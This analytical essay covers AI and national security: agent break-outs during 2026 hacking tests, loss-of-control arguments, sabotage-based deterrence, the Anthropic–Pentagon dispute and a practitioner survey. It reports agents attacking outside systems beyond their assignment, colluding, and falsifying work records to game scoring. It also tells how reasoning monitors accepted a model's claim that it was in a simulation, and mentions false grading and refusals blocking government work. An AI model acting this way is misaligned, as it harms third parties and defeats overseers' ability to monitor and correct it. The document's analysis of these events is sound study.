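RAND has since run an exercise on the fourth problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency," in which participants played the National Security Council's senior members and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI. Safety researchers have sought out security readers too. Bengio wrote *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* for the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum.

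### Agents that broke out of their tests

Mitre imagined an AGI that could "break out of the box." Sixteen months later, AI agents that nobody called AGI did so.

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone, and mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

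Some agents ran experiments that could have lost them their passing score but would give the other agents useful information. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their work, because they wrongly expected the scoring software to read those records. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Its investigators had only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, so METR's figures are estimates.

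The Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* calls the breach the first publicly documented case in which AI broke into an outside company's live systems without a human starting the attack.

Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents. In each, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had in fact connected it to the internet, and the model attacked real systems. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. In a longer assessment in September, it withdrew that judgment and called the behavior misaligned.

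The company changed its mind mainly because of one model, Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, from which fifteen systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic had at first believed it. Researchers reran the model from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. It admitted that it might cause real harm but continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the history, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

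The other models behaved differently. One stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, though in most reruns it kept going. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it did not have permission. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence in any of the four incidents.

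### Accident, warning shot or insider

Safety researchers wanted to know what the agents might have been willing to do and what in their training had led to their behavior. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outsiders to examine after such incidents, including whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior.

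Security professionals were more interested in how the agents got out. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, called the OpenAI case more of a containment story than an attacker story and argued that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, made a similar argument. Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

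Weak containment alone can't explain the Mythos 5 incident. When Anthropic simulated the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. All three faced the same weak containment, so the difference must come from the models. Containment is still necessary, because 30 percent is far too high a rate to go without it.

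Former officials treated the incident as a network security problem. In Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), former officials and security experts warned that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could expose the government to similar breaches. Chris Krebs, who ran the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in the first Trump administration, told reporters that organizations should be able to detect an AI inside their network and shut it down fast (Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026)). His advice applies whether the AI is misaligned, stolen or working for an enemy.

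Calling the attack "accidental" is accurate in that OpenAI did not mean to attack anyone, but it is misleading because the agents planned and coordinated the attack over days.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) drew attention to rivalry with China. While defending itself, Hugging Face found that an American company's model had too many safeguards to be useful, so it used a Chinese one instead. A national security reader could reasonably take this as evidence that safeguards can weaken the defender, but a safety researcher would point out that OpenAI had switched off the attackers' safeguards.

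The behavior safety researchers fear most is *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share while appearing to cooperate. Security offices have no procedure for scheming, but SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* recommends that they apply their existing procedure for insider threats by limiting what agents can reach, monitoring what they do and keeping people in charge. Senators Banks and Gillibrand used the same comparison for their bill on Pentagon contractors.

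The translation keeps the most practical part of the safety researchers' concern, that a system with legitimate access may do harm. Insider-threat programs deal with careless employees as well as spies, and Claude's behavior more closely resembles that of a careless employee. The OpenAI agents that falsified their records came closer to scheming, although their aim was a passing score.

Comparing AI models to human insiders leaves out much, however. When an insider goes wrong, the agency that hired them revokes their access and perhaps prosecutes. But a developer creates its models, and revoking one agent's access does not change the training that produced it, so the next model may behave the same way. METR asks about training runs for this reason.

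Insiders often get caught because they behave differently from their colleagues. More than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so an agent that stood out might well have been one that refused. The damage from even a very bad insider usually ends, because the person can be arrested or the network rebuilt, whereas safety researchers fear a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

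### The case for a permanent loss of control

The incidents of 2026 were over within days. To get from there to a permanent loss of control, safety researchers rely on three premises:

1. Capable systems may acquire goals that nobody intended.
2. Most goals give a system reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown.
3. People may fail to notice this, or fail to stop it.

An AI system can behave well in training while learning a goal its developers didn't intend, because many goals can produce the same behavior, as with the agent that learned to go right instead of fetching a coin. Skeptics can answer that the 2026 agents had no goals of their own and used bad judgment in pursuing the tasks people gave them. They can add that better training should improve that judgment, as it apparently did for the newer Claude models.

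This describes the Anthropic incidents well. It fits the OpenAI case less closely, because OpenAI wanted the agents to demonstrate hacking skill, but many of them tried to fool the scoring software instead. They had learned to pursue a score, a narrow but unintended goal. Nobody has shown a deployed model with a lasting, large-scale goal that its developers didn't want.

One argument about loss of control is that most goals would give an AI system reason to avoid shutdown and seek power. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, and money and computing power are useful for almost any purpose. The weak point is the claim about most goals. Developers don't choose goals at random from all the possible ones, and a system whose only goal is to finish a job by this evening has little use for power next year.

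Mythos 5's behavior provides some evidence for each side. It needed a phone number to get an email account, so it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. No one had told it to acquire money, but it sought money only for the phone number, and when it couldn't get any, it found a free email service instead. The OpenAI agents that risked their own scores to help the others also don't fit a simple picture of self-preservation. The premise becomes more plausible as developers give agents longer and more open-ended jobs, such as running a company or a military campaign.

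**Noticing and stopping.** OpenAI missed several signs, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that its models were breaking out of their test environments (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, but the company did not discover it until August. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation.

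The best reply is that the break-ins followed elementary mistakes that companies can correct. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch the same behavior. Weisiger adds that even AGI would have no reliable way into a network with no outside connection. These points are reassuring about the models of 2026, but they assume that defenders will still understand what the system is doing and that everyone will take the precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to take them, even though they employ some of the world's leading experts on this danger.

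If each premise has an even chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 percent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. To put the combined chance of the three premises that low, a skeptic would have to give each one only about a 1.4 percent chance. A person can therefore doubt every premise and still find the risk unacceptable by Compton's standard. However, nobody can calculate the probabilities of these premises the way Compton's physicists could calculate the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

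Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how people could lose control of AI even if it has no unintended goals. Companies and armies hand decisions to AI because competitors who do so are faster. Eventually people lack the skills to take the decisions back, and switching the machines off would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid. In Lacey's war, for example, a general who wanted to take back command would expect to lose, even though no machine had seized it.

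### Deterring a rival's superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* was an unusual collaboration between Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the defense executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. It combined the two communities' fears in one argument. A rival state that builds a superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone if it doesn't. Other states have a reason to stop the project either way, even if their governments disagree about which outcome is more likely.

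*Superintelligence Strategy* treats an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design the next generation of AI without people, as the most important project to stop. It describes 10,000 copies of an AI that does AI research, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year. The paper calls losing control of a full-speed recursion "highly likely and the default" with today's safeguards.

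Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten such projects with sabotage, which should discourage anyone from starting one. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage would begin with spying and covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on datacenters and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They believe that the great powers are already in this situation because datacenters are easy to find and hard to defend. To keep it stable, they want several conditions to hold:

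- Each side can see enough of the other's projects, through spying or agreed inspections, to tell a dangerous one from an ordinary AI service.
- Nobody protects large datacenters so well that sabotage becomes impossible.
- Both sides know which actions would bring which response.
- Terrorists and reckless governments can't get large numbers of advanced chips.
- Datacenters are far from cities, so that an attack on one kills few people.

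Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the first condition, detection, is harder to meet than MAIM's supporters admit. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, explains part of the reason. A model that is better at programming is also better at AI research, so a lab can approach a recursion in small steps, none of which appears to cross a line. Lacey reports that Anthropic's models already write as much as 80 percent of their own code. It is hard to say whether a rival should attack at 90 percent or at 99. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts this with a nuclear attack, which is a clear line.

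Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that vague lines can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But Americans would notice at once if the grid went down, whereas a foreign government might not notice that a lab's research had sped up.

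The critic David Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion could take only days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, which they consider long enough to intervene. Their own example of a tenfold speedup suggests that the time to intervene could still be short, because if spies needed three months to confirm a recursion, the rival would by then have made 30 months of progress at the ordinary rate.

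They add that inspections would let states agree on an earlier line with more room for error. MIRI considers this circular because a state would have to threaten sabotage to get inspections but would need inspections to know when sabotage is justified.

The RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives in loses its project anyway, while a state that defies the threat loses it only if the sabotage works.

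Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and costs 10 to build. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, going ahead has an expected value of 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10, which is positive whenever sabotage works less than 90 percent of the time. MIRI doubts that sabotage would be that reliable. In the tabletop exercises its essay describes, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never halted them.

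If sabotage fails too often to deter a rival, saboteurs could also threaten something else, such as the rival's power plants. If going ahead also brought damage of 50, sabotage would have to work only 40 percent of the time. But causing damage on that scale is an act of war, and MIRI warns that MAIM would push states toward it.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. Threats could steer the state toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection, and its defiance would reveal its intentions. They also argue that the tension comes from the race to superintelligence itself, which would tempt states to sabotage each other even if nobody had named the practice. They may well be right about the cause, but a government that takes their advice and builds up its ability to launch cyberattacks on datacenters would still give its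 rival another reason to hurry.

The fear of losing control could deter a state better than sabotage. In the same example, suppose leaders think the project, if left alone, is as likely to end in a loss of control, which they value at −100, as in success. The project then has a negative expected value even without a threat of sabotage. Leaders who dismiss the risk will be much harder to deter, as will those who accept it but consider a rival's victory just as bad. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this second attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red."

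Others at RAND prefer to make states less afraid. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that conflict over AI becomes less attractive. This works against MAIM, which depends on datacenters staying vulnerable. A resilient industry is safer from a panicked rival but harder to stop if it starts something dangerous.

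MIRI would keep the threats but set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, which foreign governments can observe more easily. Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in 2023, calling for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a datacenter that violated it. Governments that kept to such a limit would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI before anyone could prove that the danger was real.

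## Who sets the limits on a military model

An aligned model does what its developers or operators intend, but in 2026 Claude's developer, Anthropic, and one of its most important operators, the Pentagon, disagreed about how the military could use it. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to depend on a supplier that kept such limits, and declared Anthropic a national security risk. By the end of September, one federal court had thrown out that declaration and another had upheld a second version of it.

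### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together without trouble for about two years. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and eventually permitted offensive cyber operations, but they always included the two prohibitions.

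During talks that fall about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Around the same time, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that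 the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the new term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He made the designation formal on March 3 under two statutes.

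Anthropic challenged both. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. The court, as quoted by MeriTalk, weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI purchases in wartime. Lin issued a final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, 2–1, on September 25.

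In October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges would probably agree to a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

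### Two statutes and a dissent

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function to, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function to, extract data from, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
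| Must they mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

Each court could be right about the statute it interpreted, since Congress worded the two differently. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. The courts' findings about the Pentagon's motive are harder to reconcile.

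In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, they read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it to deny a function. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but he wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

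Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" covers only subversive acts carried out by deception, because it takes its meaning from the words before it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." In her view, Congress did not aim the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She added that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

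The statute's text gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one verb, and it wrote "any person" where its older statute had "an adversary." But the majority's definition covers almost everyone in the AI industry, because every major developer trains its models to refuse something, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Whether a supplier is acceptable or risky then depends mostly on whether the Secretary judges that excluding it is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available.

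### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's position needs three premises:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide, within the law, how the military uses force.
2. A supplier's contractual limits, or the values it trains into a model, could make the model fail troops during a mission.
3. Nothing short of removing the supplier would deal with that risk.

**Who decides on force.** Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, as Amodei wrote in his public refusal. Michael nevertheless accused the company of demanding an approval role in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction beyond its usage policy. Michael also described a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have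 meant this as flexibility, but an officer would reasonably see it as needing a company executive's permission during a crisis. Michael's complaint therefore has some substance within the two prohibited areas, but the record offers little support for it outside them.

In early March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. In the California case, Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government did not rebut this evidence. Michael dropped the claim in a later declaration, and government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern."

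The contractual limits couldn't have stopped a mission either, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If an officer had ignored them, the Pentagon would have been in breach of contract.

Restrictions trained into a model are a more serious worry. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The D.C. Circuit majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly during important operations. Lin gave the CDC incident less weight because Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve it and the agency was not using Claude Gov, the version for national security customers.

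Katsas also considered later versions. Anthropic trains each new model to replace the last, and he wrote that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber." Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release makes the Pentagon more dependent on what a supplier decides to train next. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version, and that the Pentagon chooses when to deploy each one.

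Her answer works well for ordinary refusals, because a few thousand realistic requests would probably reveal even rare ones. It works less well for a change that someone has hidden. Anthropic's sleeper-agent models passed standard safety evaluations, and in the grading experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview gave false grades that protected future models' refusals. The Pentagon could have used AI safety research to make a better case than Michael's four-page memo did.

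That research would not have distinguished Anthropic from other companies, though. Other companies' models also recognize tests and pursue goals their operators reject, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the only factor specific to Anthropic was the Pentagon's loss of trust in it.

Both statutes require the Secretary to determine that measures less intrusive than removal are not reasonably available. Lin found no evidence in the record that Hegseth had considered any. The Pentagon could have used ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. According to Bot Mutiny, Katsas thought Hegseth was entitled to make a "clean break" instead of investigating every contractor's use of Claude. Such an investigation would have been burdensome because many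 contractors had built Claude into their own products.

The government's later behavior weakens the claim that removal was essential. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. He may have thought that a contract would end the threat, but government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news organizations reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The government's interest in Mythos is easier to defend than Michael's email, because a government can trust a model to find flaws in software without trusting it in a weapon.

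### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case also has three premises:

1. Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.
2. Some surveillance that is lawful would still endanger Americans' liberty.
3. A supplier may refuse to support such uses without being punished for it.

**Reliability.** The Pentagon did not show that Claude was ready for autonomous weapons, and Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable." The two judges who ruled against Anthropic seemed to share its doubts about the technology. At the argument in May, Katsas said the government had to worry that "the model is still unpredictable," and Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic had cited Claude's unpredictability as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, but the judges suggested it also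 justified letting the Pentagon remove Claude entirely.

The Pentagon can reply that its own rules already require realistic testing of autonomous weapons, so it doesn't need a supplier to tell it when a model is unfit. That reply is weaker because the Pentagon has cut the staff of its testing office by nearly three-quarters. Anthropic also knows more than the Pentagon about how its models fail, though less about the missions. But unreliability can justify only a temporary limit, because Anthropic would have to lift it once a model performed well enough.

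Amodei's objection to domestic surveillance would apply even to a perfectly reliable model. He wrote to Michael that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address." Suppose officials may lawfully read anyone's public posts, and an analyst needs a week to turn one person's posts into a profile of their friends, habits and politics. A thousand analysts could profile about 50,000 people a year. If a model did the same work in a minute, enough copies of it could profile the whole country, and each step would be as lawful as before.

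The argument for having Congress fix outdated laws instead is that voters can't remove Amodei, and that another executive could use the same power over the military to block something most Americans want. But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds when the government's own lawyers interpret it for secret programs, because people who don't know they are under surveillance can't challenge it in court. Neither ruling settled whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be legal.

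Nobody in the dispute denied that a company may turn down military work. Thayer, who supported the Pentagon in court, agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product on which missions depend. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. The disagreement is about what the Pentagon may do to a company beyond taking its business elsewhere.

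Katsas and Lin drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same events. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won the $200 million agreement, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had also kept its two limits for years, and that nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public.

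The dates can't settle this, because Amodei's final refusal was itself a public statement. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas, since it came two days before that statement and demanded a contract term, not silence. Michael's memo supports Lin, since he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Hegseth's order that contractors end *all* business with Anthropic is the hardest part to explain as a security measure. A company that sells the Army boots poses no danger to a weapon by using Claude to answer customer emails. The government conceded that no statute authorized the order. (Henderson did not reach the question of free speech, because she thought the statute alone decided the case for Anthropic.)

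### Safeguard or contamination

Much of the argument is about Anthropic's practice of training Claude on a written "constitution" of principles. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the D.C. Circuit that this training leads Claude to balance helpfulness against harm and to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Anthropic sees this as a safeguard. A list of forbidden tasks can't cover every situation, so the company tries to give the model principles that will also apply in new ones.

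Michael, who is also the Pentagon's technology chief, said in March that values built into Claude would "pollute" the military supply chain. In California, the government's lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning," a term that security researchers normally use for tampering by an attacker. The lawyers feared that Anthropic would "surreptitiously alter" Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments."

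Both descriptions refer to the same technique, and the Pentagon can't avoid the problem by buying a model with no values. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, was the model most likely to use nuclear weapons in Rivera and colleagues' simulated crises. Training a model to carry out every lawful order also gives it a value, and someone still has to decide what it should do when an order may be unlawful.

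A more useful distinction is between restrictions the buyer knows about and those it doesn't. If a supplier discloses that a model will refuse certain tasks, and testers can confirm it, the refusal is a limitation of the product, like a truck's inability to cross deep water. Commanders can plan around it or buy something else. If the supplier conceals the restriction, commanders may discover it only when they are relying on the model. Anthropic fully disclosed its two contractual limits, so Henderson's dissent seems persuasive about them.

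The constitution is a harder case because Anthropic can publish a principle such as respect for political freedom but can't list in advance every request the principle will lead Claude to refuse. An officer planning to jam an enemy's television stations, for example, might not know how Claude would apply that principle. The Pentagon therefore has some reason to worry about trained values even when the supplier is honest.

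### OpenAI's agreement and the rule on disabling models

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. He said the Pentagon already reflected both in law and policy. OpenAI would also build technical safeguards. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" as "safety theater."

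According to Altman, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to prevent similar things. The main difference is that a limit restating current law and policy may stop applying when the government changes them, whereas Anthropic's limits would have stayed until Anthropic agreed to remove them. The Pentagon could accept limits based on current law and policy without giving a supplier any authority over lawful operations.

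The contract language leaves open what the technical safeguards will block. If they ever block a lawful request, OpenAI's model creates the same operational problem as Claude, and the D.C. Circuit's definition of a supply-chain risk would seem to cover it. If they block only unlawful requests, both sides should be content, but the software would have to distinguish lawful requests from unlawful ones, which military lawyers often find difficult. If they never block anything, Amodei's description is fair.

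NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, bars all suppliers from disabling a fielded AI system without approval. This addresses the fear that Michael raised in March without excluding any supplier. Anthropic should find the rule easy to obey, since it says it can't shut down a deployed model. But the rule does nothing about the values a supplier trains into its next model, which worried Katsas more.

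If a developer learned months later that a model in military use had misbehaved, as Anthropic did with its January break-in, the rule would also require it to persuade the government before anyone switched the model off. That requirement is defensible because a sudden shutdown during an operation could kill people. The Pentagon therefore needs staff who can judge such a warning quickly and will take it seriously even from a company they distrust.

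## What national security practitioners say when asked

Many people in the national security community support limits on military AI similar to those Anthropic sought for Claude, which the Pentagon rejected. In a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), slightly more than half of respondents wanted to prohibit lethal force without human authorization, and about as many wanted to prohibit AI in mass surveillance.

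IST sent 350 invitations to a survey of more than 70 questions, and 111 people responded between April 30 and July 15, 2026. About 87 percent had served or were still serving in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Of those with government experience, 47 percent had worked at the Pentagon, 36 percent at the State Department and 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President.

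### Threats, red lines and speed

When IST asked for the top three threats that AI poses to national security, 72 percent of respondents included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next, at 51 percent. Thirty-nine percent named security holes in AI systems, and the same share named people gradually ceding agency to AI, which can happen without an adversary or a misaligned AI.

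On military uses, respondents worried most that AI would speed up decisions beyond commanders' control, and 62 percent put this among their top three concerns. Fully autonomous lethal weapons ranked second, and an adversary's AI eroding American superiority, the danger that most concerns Hegseth, ranked third. Hardly any respondents opposed military AI as such. Only 2 percent saw no significant opportunity in it, and 73 percent named cyber defense among its most promising uses.

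| Proposed red line | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Only people may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| AI may not start military actions that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of an operation | 65% |
| No lethal force without human authorization | 56% |
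| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The first line adds little to existing policy, since the United States has already said that people should keep control of nuclear decisions. The 56 percent figure on lethal force is more informative, because Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. But some respondents may have read "human authorization" loosely enough to include an order a commander gives an hour before the attack.

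A smaller group of 42, mostly defense and weapons experts, answered questions about AI in nuclear command. Half were concerned about integrating it, 21 percent were positive, and the rest had neutral or mixed views. Their most common worries, each cited by 62 percent, were faulty AI recommendations and people trusting AI too much under time pressure. In written comments, they feared a launch by mistake more than a deliberate attack. Several thought they might come to trust traceable, rule-based software but could not trust language models.

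On AI development, 38 percent of respondents wanted to balance speed and safety evenly, 32 percent favored safety and 29 percent favored speed. IST calls this slightly skewed toward caution, but the three-point gap amounts to three or four people. The strongest preferences are better evidence of caution, since about 13 people would strongly prioritize safety and only about two would strongly prioritize speed. Respondents also favored arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, with 61 percent in support and 10 percent opposed.

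### What the questions on control and catastrophe measure

The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

It is hard to say exactly what the respondents were estimating, because the survey report does not print the questionnaire and the press release describes the scenario differently. In the report, AI "operates outside human control." OpenAI's agents did so for days in July 2026, so by that description the event had arguably happened before the results came out. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it," which is much closer to the permanent loss of control that safety researchers fear.

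IST also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Forty percent of respondents said 5 percent or more, so the median was below 5 percent. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Someone who held the median views on both loss of control and catastrophe would expect fewer than one in six losses of control to kill 10 million people, even with 14 extra years for the deaths to occur. Most respondents therefore probably had in mind something milder than a machine takeover, although a few may have imagined a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

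The catastrophe question also covers more than loss of control. A terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen would count too.

IST then asked how much of this risk society should accept in return for the benefits of AI leadership. About 35 percent set the limit below 1 percent, 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to choose. The survey's best-known result, that 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit, comes from the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions:

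- 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit.
- 9 put the risk and the limit in the same range.
- 22 put the risk in a lower range.

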